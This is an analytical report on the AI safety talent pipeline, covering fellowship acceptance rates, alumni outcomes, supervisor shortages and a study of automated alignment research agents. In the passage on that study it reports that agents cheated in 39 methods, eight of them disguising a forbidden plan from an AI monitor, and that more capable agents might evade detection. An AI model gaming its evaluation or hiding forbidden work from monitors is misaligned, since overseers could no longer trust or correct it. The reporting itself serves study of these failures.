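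This is a rough guess from someone who was encouraging people to apply. It fits the figures for MATS, which offered places to about 4.3% of applicants in summer 2025 and 5.7% a year later. But Pivotal's own rate seems to have fallen slightly, from an estimated 3.5% to about 3%. Even if the rate stayed constant, the number of people applying could have changed if each of them now sends more applications.

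### Why programmes leave places empty

Żurek found that many technical fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. At least a few governance fellowships do too, despite having plenty of applicants. A programme with many applicants and unfilled places has enough money and space to accept more people, so something else must be stopping it. The remaining applicants may fall below its standard, or mentors may find nobody who suits their project.

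It may also miss some good applicants. Żurek points out that even the best assessments correlate only moderately with later job performance, and that a small team with thousands of applications can't spend long on each. She says staff at these programmes are usually sceptical of using language models to review CVs, except to remove obvious mismatches, though MATS relied on one much more heavily in summer 2026.

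The applicant who kept the log was at first rejected from every SPAR project. Two mentors who had interviewed the applicant wrote to ask whether they had been admitted, and were surprised to learn of the rejection. It had resulted from a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and SPAR let the applicant in. An applicant whose mentors hadn't written would have been counted as unsuccessful.

### How many jobs there are for graduates

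Estimates of the number of new posts depend heavily on the count of the field and the growth rate used. Kidd put the growth of "deployed research talent" at 25% a year, and McAleese's two counts imply 40% a year for the whole field. At those rates, a field of 1,100 full-time equivalents would add 275 to 440 posts a year.

| Size of the field | Yearly growth | New posts a year | Technical fellows finishing in 2026 per new post |
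|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (McAleese, technical only) | 16–26% | 96–156 | 13 to 26 |
| 1,100 (McAleese, all work) | 25–40% | 275–440 | 5 to 9 |
| 3,000 (an illustration of 80,000 Hours' "a few thousand") | 25–40% | 750–1,200 | 2 to 3 |

Vacancies also arise when people leave. If a tenth of the 1,100 workers left each year, that would open another 110 posts. But many vacancies go to experienced people or to newcomers who never did a fellowship, so there could still be fewer openings for recent fellows than the table shows.

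Growth in 2026 may have been faster than in the years used to calculate these rates, since projected giving by the main funders more than tripled. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that Jacob Tsimerman's new institute wanted 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by that September. If it hired 100, this one employer would create almost a quarter as many posts as the 440 in the table. But these posts may not suit many fellowship graduates, because MATS and similar programmes mainly look for people who can run experiments on language models.

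### The study of 647 alumni

Every row of the table implies that many graduates won't find a job in the field soon. Yet Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that around 80% of fellowship alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay examined 647 profiles from nine programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. If 80% of the technical fellows of 2026 also stayed, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people, more than doubling McAleese's count of the field within a year.

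Some fellows appear more than once in the totals. Clay found that 139 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship.

| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos (European policy) | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
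| All nine programmes | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA seems to lead to other fellowships more often than MATS does. People also moved between programmes, with 13 links between MATS and SPAR and 13 between GovAI and ERA. Some moves are less obvious, such as that of a fellow listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* who has a doctorate in alignment and had already completed MATS and LASR, a technical fellowship in London.

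Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of alumni went on to another fellowship. A commenter reasonably replied that some people need six months to change careers and others need three. But a second fellowship uses a place that a new person could have had, and some people may take one because they can't find a job. Clay's data can't distinguish them from people who need more time. If the average fellow does about 1.2 fellowships, 2,000 to 2,500 completed fellowships represent roughly 1,700 to 2,100 people, so repeat fellows explain only a small part of the gap.

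Missing alumni could explain much more, because Clay could include only people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, by Clay's estimate a third to a half of all alumni. The true share who stayed in the field would be 27% to 40% if everyone else had left, and about 90% if everyone else had stayed. It is probably below 80%, because people who have moved to unrelated careers have less reason to advertise an AI safety fellowship.

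Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data, then judged each case by eye, and he described the 80% as a rough indication. When readers were surprised by how high it was, he pointed to MATS's similar figure, which has its own weaknesses. The profiles also included people who were still on a fellowship, and counting any of them as working in the field would have raised the share even though they had no job in it. He estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams, and whether they belong in the 80% depends on what they do there.

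The gap between graduates and jobs is also smaller than it appears, because McAleese's list misses many academics and probably some safety staff at AI companies. A fellow who returns to a doctorate on interpretability, for example, has stayed in the field without filling a new post at an organisation on the list.

These corrections make the two sets of figures compatible, but there are still too few jobs for everyone. Even if the field has 3,000 workers and grows by 40%, it adds 1,200 posts for at least 1,700 technical fellows, not counting governance fellows. Clay's alumni also graduated when programmes were smaller. Żurek doubted that the share who stay could be much above 80% across all the later-stage fellowships, and thought it might well be lower for short or remote ones. For 2026 graduates, a share well below 80% seems more likely, at least in their first year.

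### What applicants spend

The applicant with the log recorded about 60 hours of work on seven applications.

| Programme | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | rejected after a work test |
| Astra | 15.5 | offer, accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | offer, after a mistaken rejection |
| LASR | 4 | withdrew before the final interview |
| ERA | 3.5 | offer |
| MARS, a part-time research programme | 3 to 4 | rejected in the second round |
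| Center for Human-Compatible AI internship | 3 | undecided at the time of writing |

Astra accepted the coding test and references already prepared for MATS, which saved two hours not counted in the table. The applicant could also reuse answers written for MATS in other applications with little change. This applicant was unusually strong, with a first-author conference paper and a perfect score on the coding test, and still received no offer from MATS. Most applicants can't expect to get three offers from 60 hours of work.

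The log also omits time spent finding out what to apply for. Garg, who had applied for AI safety positions for several months with little success, writes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* that applying mainly meant reading one mentor or project page after another. Because application windows are short, applicants often have to do this for several programmes at once. Larkin recommends filling in the expression-of-interest forms that nearly every programme keeps open between rounds.

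Pivotal estimated that its application form took most people two to four hours. At an acceptance rate of 3%, about 33 people apply for each place and together spend 67 to 133 hours on the form. For 25 places, the total is 1,700 to 3,300 hours, compared with about 9,000 hours of work by 25 full-time fellows over nine weeks. Most of the applicants' hours serve only to select the fellows. Pivotal later cut the main form to under an hour and each mentor's section to 15 to 30 minutes.

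To help people decide whether to apply, Pivotal published a calculator. It treats the application as a bet:

Expected value = chance of success × (stipend and expenses + other benefits − income given up) + value of information − cost of applying

Pivotal gives the example of a professional who values an hour at £60 and has a 10% chance of being accepted. The fellowship would bring £7,500 in stipend and expenses, plus contacts, training and impact that this person values at £10,000, but it would cost £16,000 in lost income. Acceptance is therefore worth £1,500, and a 10% chance of it is worth £150. Pivotal adds £10 for what the applicant learns from applying. If the application takes three hours, it uses £180 of the applicant's time, for an expected loss of £20. If it takes two hours, the expected gain is £40.

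The result in the example is sensitive to an hour's work, and even more to the £10,000, which nobody can measure. Pivotal also benefits from having more applicants to choose from, so it has an interest in people giving generous answers, though it did say that some people shouldn't apply.

One discouraged applicant replied that the calculation left out several drawbacks of applying. Someone looking for work may already be making as many applications as they have energy for, so time spent applying to Pivotal leaves less for jobs they are more likely to get. Programmes with thousands of applicants seldom give feedback, so applicants learn very little from a rejection. Applying for likelier positions also makes it easier to get several offers at once and compare them. Repeated rejection is also demoralising.

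Pivotal answered that applicants could account for most of this by putting a higher price on their time, up to £200 an hour for an unemployed person who hates applying. That works in the formula, but few people know what price to put on losing confidence. The applicant's objection is strongest for people with a small chance of success wherever they apply, who keep losing time and confidence and may never learn that they should stop.

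### Rejection letters

In 2026 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum collected rejection letters from about 20 organisations and used an AI model to compare them. Almost all the letters told applicants to reapply. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is useful to beginners but irritating to people who have already taken its courses. A few gave almost no advice.

The author wanted organisations to distinguish applicants who had narrowly missed a place from those who needed more training, had applied to the wrong track or were unlikely ever to suit the work. ML4Good, which runs introductory training camps, already had seven versions of its rejection letter. It put near misses on a waiting list and invited overqualified applicants to teach. MATS sent detailed comments, largely written by a language model, to one applicant about their work test after they had reached the third round. The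 Horizon accelerator, for people entering American policy work, invited its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington at its own expense.

Individual feedback takes time from people who are already short of it. One commenter warned that in some countries it can create legal risk, for instance if it suggests unlawful discrimination. The commenter proposed telling all applicants what strong candidates did on a test and where weaker ones fell short. This would take little time per applicant and teach them more than advice to try again. Programmes could also avoid some simple mistakes. The Center for Human-Compatible AI accidentally invited every applicant to the next stage, rejected many of them an hour later, and rejected them again the following week.

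Both the forum author and Żurek suggested that programmes refer strong rejected applicants to one another. Under Żurek's version, someone who almost got into one programme could go straight to the second round of another. That would save the applicant hours and the second programme some reading. Programmes would have to trust one another's judgement, and the forum author wasn't sure they would. Data protection law might also limit a shared database, although applicants can agree to have their details shared. Since several programmes have empty places, a small trial between two of them seems worthwhile.

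### Whether the surplus shows a shortage of mentors

Some people in the field argue that a surplus of applicants doesn't mean the field has too many people. Newcomers need time with a senior researcher to become senior themselves, and each senior researcher can supervise only a few. Once those places are full, programmes will turn people away even if there is far more useful work than anyone can do. On this view, a newcomer who gets in and is willing to teach later is especially valuable, because they'll relieve the shortage of supervisors.

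A critic on the forum replied that this gives additional people little reason to apply. If 200 supervisors can each take two people, the field trains 400 whether 4,000 apply or 8,000. The critic allowed that a bigger pool may contain better people, including some who need less supervision, and that others may become senior without a fellowship. However, an applicant who takes a place that would have gone to someone equally willing to teach doesn't add a mentor to the field.

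The shortage may also have changed by the time today's newcomers are senior. The person who made the original argument thought it safe to assume that present shortages would continue unless there was evidence against it. That assumption is a weak basis for a plan that takes several years to produce results, since the field's funding went from scarce to plentiful in less than three years.

Some fellowship places go unfilled. If mentors' time were the only limit, every programme with a surplus of suitable applicants would be full. MATS also turns away most of the people who offer to mentor. These facts suggest that selectors consider some of the surplus applicants unsuitable, rightly or wrongly, and that fellowships could find more mentors than they use.

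A shortage of supervisors is more plausible after the fellowship than during it. Programmes found enough mentors for 2,000 to 2,500 technical fellows in 2026, but employing a junior researcher takes much more of a supervisor's time than mentoring a fellow, and Żurek reports that organisations short of senior staff prefer people who can already work alone. Too few supervisors could therefore leave a surplus of graduates even when there is money for salaries.

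Careers advisers answering questions on the forum accepted that the shortage of mentors reduces the value of one more person trying to enter technical safety work, though they still often recommended it to people with the right abilities. They thought the problem was much smaller for people who came through a doctorate or a software engineering job. Universities and technology companies provide the years of supervision that safety organisations can't, and the skills remain useful to people who don't find a safety job.

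## The shortage of research supervisors

The main evidence that employers lack people to supervise newcomers comes from two sets of interviews by MATS, with 31 people in early 2024 and 23 in late 2025. Both times, organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments, but a lack of managers or senior researchers limited how many they could take on.

### The 2024 interviews

yams, Jones and colleagues published the first study in May 2024 as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams is a forum username). They began it to test a claim they often heard, that AI safety's main shortage was of research leaders. The interviews were anonymous and lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. Interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. Ryan Kidd, who edited the study, later described them on the podcast Into AI Safety as 31 leaders or hiring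 managers at all the major AI safety labs, which makes the group sound more uniform than it was.

The study described how MATS divided workers into Connectors (who set agendas), Iterators (who run experiments) and Amplifiers (who manage). Demand for each type depended on the kind and size of organisation.

| Employer or funder | Most wanted | Next most wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
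| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators who could work through it with little help. Small organisations also wanted Iterators, but rarely a Connector, because most had formed around one founder's ideas and needed people to test them. One interviewee said that plenty of people had bad ideas, so another person with big ideas would be useful only if the ideas were really good.

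Founders could usually manage a very small organisation themselves, but at around 20 staff they began to need Amplifiers to look after people and projects. yams and colleagues concluded that the claim about research leaders was only partly right. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even these often needed someone good with people more than someone with a strong research vision. Several interviewees thought one person rarely had both strengths.

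A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected in the comments that management was the most important role the team was hiring for, and that a lack of managers would probably limit the team's growth. One of the study's contributors replied that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The contributor estimated that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. Iterators will therefore always outnumber the other roles in a count of the people an organisation wants, even when the organisation can't hire them until it has found the managers.

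Another reader said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious weakness in the study, because a Connector who starts a new organisation may create jobs for many Iterators, and existing organisations' hiring plans wouldn't reflect that value.

### What had changed by late 2025

John Teichman carried out the second set of interviews for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. He spoke mostly to founders, hiring managers and team or programme leads at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Fewer of them worked on governance than on technical safety, so the findings on governance are weaker.

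Employers still wanted Iterators most, and demand for Amplifiers was growing. Employers' views of Connectors had changed most. Few organisations had wanted Connectors in 2024, but most of the technical organisations now expected them to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the everyday experimental work. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, but that AI companies increasingly wanted Iterators with exceptional research taste, or people somewhere between an Iterator and a Connector.

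The second study didn't break down its findings by organisation size, so there is no way to check whether organisations with 10 to 30 staff still put Amplifiers first. Some of the apparent change may also come from MATS having spoken to different people.

Both studies rest on impressions gathered by MATS, a training provider. MATS chose whom to interview, kept their names private and rarely gave the number who held each view. It also has an interest in the 2025 study's conclusion that fellowships are an important way for employers to find staff. But Teichman also reported employers' complaint that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently. Findings like this are more credible because they are awkward for MATS.

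### How the shortage sustains itself

Teichman starts from the familiar point that each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, even if there is money to employ more. An organisation whose senior staff have no time left can therefore hire only people who need little supervision. It also has to keep hiring mistakes rare, because correcting them takes senior staff time too.

This makes employers cautious about whom they believe. They learn more about a candidate from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague who has, than from CVs, interviews or even published papers. An able applicant whom nobody in the field knows may never get a first job, and so miss the years of guided work that would have made them senior. This leaves the field with fewer supervisors a few years later.

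References also affect who gets grants. Kidd said on Into AI Safety that the field's top researchers are often its top strategic advisers too, and that funders look for references from them before giving a new organisation its first funding. This helps people who can spend time in Berkeley or London, where those researchers work. Someone elsewhere may do equally good work but have nobody to vouch for it.

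The explanation is plausible, but some steps are weaker than others. The limit on supervision varies between people. Neel Nanda has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, though they will have needed less of his time than employees would. Teichman also found that internal headcount rules stopped some large organisations from hiring even though they had room for more staff.

### A model of supervisors and applicants

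A simple model shows how quickly applicants could outnumber the people able to supervise them. Suppose each supervisor trains 3 juniors over 4 years, and one in five of those juniors becomes a supervisor. Before any departures, the number of supervisors grows each year by:

Juniors per supervisor × share who become supervisors ÷ years of training = 3 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.15, or 15%

If the number of supervisors grows by 15% a year, it will be 1.52 times as large after three years (1.15³). If the number of applicants grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, the rate Kidd gave for MATS, it will be 5.83 times as large (1.8³). There would then be about 3.8 times as many applicants per supervisor.

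All the numbers for supervisors are invented for illustration. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Yearly growth in supervisors | Applicants per supervisor after three years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 3.8 |
| Each supervisor trains 6 juniors | 30% | 2.7 |
| Training takes 2 years | 30% | 2.7 |
| Two juniors in five become supervisors | 30% | 2.7 |
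| One junior in ten becomes a supervisor | 7.5% | 4.7 |
| Every junior becomes a supervisor | 75% | 1.1 |
| 5% of supervisors leave each year | 10% | 4.4 |
| Recruits from other fields add 10% a year | 25% | 3.0 |
| Applicants grow by 23% a year | 15% | 1.2 |

At Kidd's rate, the number of applicants would grow slightly faster than the number of supervisors even if every junior became a supervisor. To stop the ratio of applicants to supervisors from rising, each supervisor would also have to take more juniors or train them faster. But the ratio would rise much less if applicants grew by 23% a year, as completed applications to MATS did between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Supervisors could then keep pace if about three juniors in ten became supervisors.

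The share of juniors who become supervisors is the least certain number in the model. There seems to be no public estimate of it for AI safety, and people disagree about what juniors need to become supervisors. In a forum discussion shortly after FTX collapsed, one commenter expected the best juniors to be ready to lead teams after a year or two. Another doubted that people would become great senior researchers without working alongside experienced ones. MATS could help by publishing how many of its fellows from 2022 and 2023 now supervise others.

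In the model, juniors finish training at a steady rate. In practice, a sudden increase in training would produce no extra supervisors for several years. The model also counts every applicant, including those who would do poor work under any supervisor. If most of the additional applicants are unsuitable, the ratio will rise but the real shortage will not get much worse.

### What research managers do

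Research managers take over the parts of supervision that don't need a leading researcher. MATS created this support partly because mentors often had only one or two hours a week for fellows and needed that time for technical questions.

*About my Job*, by a research manager who worked at MATS in London in 2025, describes the weekly routine. The manager met each fellow for about half an hour to review progress, question the plan and set goals for the next week. They also worked out which uncertainties to raise at the fellow's next meeting with the mentor. Work between meetings took about another hour per fellow, but varied a lot from week to week. It included commenting on drafts, helping with job and grant applications, tidying notes for mentors and sorting out practical problems.

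At 90 minutes per fellow, 120 fellows would need 180 hours of research managers' time each week, or four and a half full-time people. Fellows in the extension also need support, and if MATS had 135 to 270 of them at once, as its 2026 plans could imply, the total would be 380 to 590 hours a week. That would take about 19 to 29 managers if each spent half of a 40-hour week on fellows. *About my Job* is an account by a research manager who spent less than half their time on fellows, having taken on events, internal projects and the management of other research managers.

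80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck. The posts are hard to fill because they require management experience, people skills and some knowledge of AI safety research. Most people who care about AI safety would also rather do research than manage it. The article draws heavily on a conversation with Kidd, so it is not independent of MATS's view, although 80,000 Hours says other leaders told it similar things.

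The article also argues that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well. *About my Job* is by someone who had been a product manager in financial technology for ten years, and who could help some fellows set priorities without understanding their projects deeply. But a research manager also has to tell fellows when a plan is poor. The author found this difficult, and warned that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow to run experiments that nobody learns from. To give that criticism, a manager needs to know roughly where a project fits in the field, even if they couldn't have done the research themselves.

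MATS recruits on this basis. Its job advertisement *Research Manager*, for posts starting in January 2027, asks for two to five years' experience in some combination of research, management, policy work or mentoring. It accepts engineering project managers and coaches, and offers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley. The 2024 study had already found that people with Amplifiers' skills were common outside AI safety, and that organisations often successfully hired such people who had little background in the field. The shortage therefore seems to come partly from where organisations look and partly from what people in AI safety want to do, and where organisations look should be easier to change.

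Another proposal is for junior researchers without a full-time job to spend about three months as contract research managers. One such researcher, who had managed six groups in a part-time programme, argued that the work teaches people how different mentors work and gives them contacts at several organisations. They would have to pause their own research, so he recommended it mainly to people who had already published.

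Research managers may do more for the quality of projects than for the number of people the field can train. The median MATS mentor credited them with a 10% gain. If that meant each supervisor in the model could train 10% more juniors, the number of supervisors would grow by 16.5% a year instead of 15%, and applicants per supervisor would still rise by a factor of 3.7. The contributor's estimate of 5 to 10 extra Iterators per manager is much higher because those managers run a team, which is a larger job than supporting a fellow who already has a mentor.

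### Trials, references and bounties

Employers told MATS that they wanted to watch candidates for longer before hiring them. In three months, a fellow who can set their own direction may look much the same as one who works well only under close supervision. The extra 6 to 12 months of the MATS extension should reveal the difference. A longer trial improves hiring decisions, but it also takes more of a supervisor's time, so fewer people get a chance.

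Some organisations instead suggested four-week trials, used only to assess people for a job. MATS estimated that these would assess four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. Only three four-week trials fit into a 12-week fellowship, so reaching that figure would also require assessing more people at once. Nanda has used a short trial of this kind to choose fellows. In one round, about 32 candidates worked online for five weeks, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About 8 went on to the main programme, chosen largely on the basis of the sprint.

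Short trials are good for finding people whom CV screening would miss, and long trials are good for judging how independently someone works. A sensible arrangement would offer long trials only to people who did well in short ones.

Structured references from mentors would take less effort. Employers told Teichman that an ordinary academic reference is nearly useless, because professors praise all their students. They would trust a known AI safety researcher who rated a fellow separately on research taste, speed, communication and independence. The mentor has already spent months with the fellow, so writing the reference takes little extra time, and several employers could use the same one.

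Employers may find mentors' references hard to use. MATS mentors tend to rate a fellow they like highly on everything, so four separate ratings may contain little more information than one. Mentors also have a reason to be generous, since they want their fellows to find jobs. An employer would need to see how each mentor had rated earlier fellows, because a 9 means more from a mentor who rarely gives one. References also wouldn't help people who never got a mentor.

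A newcomer about to join MATS proposed using bounties instead of supervision. Researchers would publish questions they wanted answered, organisations would attach prize money, and anyone could try to answer them. Strong entrants would earn money and proof of their ability. Software and cybersecurity projects already recruit some people this way.

An experienced MATS mentor objected that checking the answers to bounties would take too long. It is also hard to write a question that is both important and precise enough to judge. The mentor expected an hour of supervising fellows to produce more research than an hour of setting and judging bounties. This is a strong objection, because a bounty can attract any number of poor answers, and experts must spend time rejecting each one.

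The proposer suggested paying people through a prediction market if their papers were later widely cited. That would reduce the checking, but it would take a long time to pay out and favour people who already had a network to cite them. Another commenter pointed out that people need money for rent and computing while they do the work. He said he could justify nine months of research on a £40,000 salary with a possible £20,000 bonus, but not nine unpaid months for a probable £60,000. Bounties seem most useful for small problems that can be tested automatically, such as making a program run faster, and these also need the least supervision.

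Employers' other suggestions would let juniors learn from people outside the small group of senior safety researchers. MATS reported that fellows could practise on a large shared codebase, where they would have to understand other people's code and have their changes reviewed. Any good software engineer could do much of the reviewing. People who wanted to work in governance could join a congressional office or government agency, where they would learn how officials make decisions. Much of this is hard to learn from reading, and few AI safety researchers could teach it.

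### AI tools and demand for juniors

AI tools may ease the shortage by giving newcomers some of the help a supervisor would. One student doing alignment research without an academic affiliation said AI systems had helped with fast feedback, summaries of earlier work and planning experiments. But the employers Teichman interviewed reported that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones did. Senior engineers noticed when a model had designed a program badly and told it what to change, while juniors often accepted code that somebody had to rewrite later.

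The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who donates to MATS and has MATS as a sponsor, was more hopeful about the effect in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 podcast interview with Kidd. He said coding agents were beginning to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. Both accounts can be right, because newcomers can now build experiments that once required a skilled programmer, but so can everyone else, which gives employers less reason to pay someone mainly for that skill.

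The employers expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. These were opinions, and the study did not measure how juniors and seniors performed with the same tools. If the prediction is right, the shortage of supervisors could get worse, because junior staff learn to judge experiments partly by running hundreds of them. An organisation that gives that work to AI agents saves money immediately, while the loss of a future supervisor affects the whole field, so no single employer has much reason to prevent it. In the model, if each supervisor trained 2 juniors instead of 3, the number of supervisors would grow by 10% a year rather than 15%.

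### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

During Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how much of an Iterator's work AI agents could already do, and published the results in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Anthropic had reported in an earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem: how to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one.

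The new study covered ten known failures of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, four agents wrote a survey of earlier research. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and shared the result with the other agents.

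Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public tests of the failure, using the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

Share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so a method had to work on every test. The agents couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

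The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods usually did better than the untrained model in Petri, a tool in which one AI system tries to draw bad behaviour out of another in conversation.

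For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and overtook it after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

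Anthropic highlights the result on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The agents' figure is the average final result of several long searches, while the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, including the weak ones. Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the one with the highest score, which will have been partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

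The experiment most relevant to the shortage of supervisors tested whether agents benefited from an experienced researcher's direction. In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests agents may not need a senior researcher to suggest a method when the goal is already clear. However, agents in both groups had read a survey of human research, and most of their methods improved on published ones. In a single test on sycophancy, removing that survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%.

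The check on general abilities was weak. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed the evaluation because it had so few test questions that it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's claim that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities is stronger than the data support.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent retrained the same model to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and more capable ones might evade it.

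In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced these scores, so the result is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

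Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would receive for eight hours. The comparison leaves out the computing used for training and the work of the people who chose the failures and selected and checked the tests. Before accepting a test, team members read about 25 examples and 25 model answers.

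An employer with a well-defined failure and a good set of tests can now use AI agents cheaply instead of hiring several junior Iterators. It still needs someone to decide which failures matter and whether a test measures them, which senior researchers can do but newcomers mostly can't. Where no reliable test exists, agents create the same problem as bounties, because they can produce 150 answers to a question in two days and a senior researcher then has to find out whether any of them is right.

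## Operations staff, founders and mid-career entrants

Even an AI safety organisation with money, research ideas and AI agents to run its experiments needs people to pay salaries, negotiate contracts, recruit staff and run programmes. People in the field call this work operations. Field-building, which overlaps with operations, means bringing people and money into AI safety and directing them to useful work, for example by running fellowships or advising donors. People who do either are usually called "generalists", a loose label that often includes designers, communications staff and anyone else outside research and policy.

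### Hundreds of applicants for an unfilled post

Topaz, a co-founder of Kairos, which runs SPAR, wrote with three colleagues in April 2026 that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. For other posts, they wrote, hundreds of people may apply, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements: strong commitment to the mission, good knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

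Each added job requirement shrinks the pool of qualified applicants quickly. If 500 people apply for a post, 50 might have enough professional experience and 50 might know the field well. If the two qualities were unrelated, about five applicants would have both. The real number is probably lower, because someone who has spent fifteen years running a hospital department has had little time to follow debates about AI risk.

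In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek describes employers as choosing between juniors who share their aims and experienced people who don't. She thinks heads of operations and chiefs of staff (who take over part of a leader's work) are especially scarce. Leaving one of these posts empty can delay hiring for several others, since nobody has time to recruit and manage the researchers the organisation could afford.

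Some operations jobs, such as accountant or lawyer, are easier to fill because organisations can usually hire from outside the field. But a programme manager may have to judge which applicants and projects deserve support, so employers want someone who already knows the field. They are also wary of training juniors for operations, because a mistake with contracts or payroll can harm the whole organisation, whereas a weak research project by an intern mostly wastes a mentor's time.

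Employers disagree about which requirement to relax. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) draws on seven interviews and one written response, mostly from field-building and governance organisations. Some employers put commitment first because they thought a new hire could learn about the field later. Others put professional skill first and thought that anyone who accepted the field's salaries had already shown some commitment.

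Most of these employers relied on personal connections to fill posts. One leader of a small research organisation said operations hiring was not among its main problems, because a referral had recently solved it. But if the person hired came from another AI safety employer, that employer now has a vacancy to fill.

### The case for training more generalists

In 2025 a graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who haven't yet started university, argued that AI safety training was geared too heavily towards researchers. The graduate counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. Newcomers therefore aimed for research, and some later moved into advocacy or management, relying on what was probably their second-best skill. Someone in the top 6% for research ability might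 miss a fellowship and never discover that they were in the top 1% at government work.

The evidence came from about 30 hours of research, conversations with people in the field and a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism. The leaders most wanted to recruit people skilled in leadership, policy and dealing with the media. But the survey covered effective altruism as a whole, so it is weaker evidence about AI safety.

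The graduate also imagined two candidates for a senior management job. One was a former MATS fellow who had become a research manager. The other had an MBA, had managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. The graduate thought employers would prefer the former fellow because a MATS fellowship looks like proof of commitment.

An experienced hiring manager replied that they would choose the first candidate, but for a different reason. They could teach a technical person to manage adequately, but couldn't teach the other candidate enough to decide which research to prioritise. The graduate said this changed their mind. The argument is strong for roles managing researchers but weak for running events or recruitment. The hiring manager also recalled four successful hires who had looked less committed on paper than either candidate. The manager might have missed two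 or three of them if the person reading the CVs hadn't recognised what was unusual about them.

Topaz and colleagues went further, calling the shortage of generalists one of the field's largest talent gaps and a tighter constraint than the shortage of researchers. They expected about seven non-research fellowships to train around 300 people in 2026, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 from research fellowships. They estimated that programmes training field-builders led to only 5 to 10 hires a year. They had run training programmes for two years, hired staff and spoken to about 30 senior leaders in the previous six months. But they didn't publish the interviews, and they announced a new programme for generalists in the same post.

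The numbers of fellows are weaker evidence of imbalance than they look. Topaz and colleagues also estimated that a few hundred people did non-research work, compared with a few thousand researchers. If those figures are 300 and 3,000, the 2026 programmes would train slightly more generalists relative to the existing workforce, with one new generalist for every existing one and 0.7 to 0.8 new researchers for every existing researcher. The lack of qualified applicants for each post is better evidence, but its strength depends on whether employers' requirements are reasonable.

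### The Generator Residency

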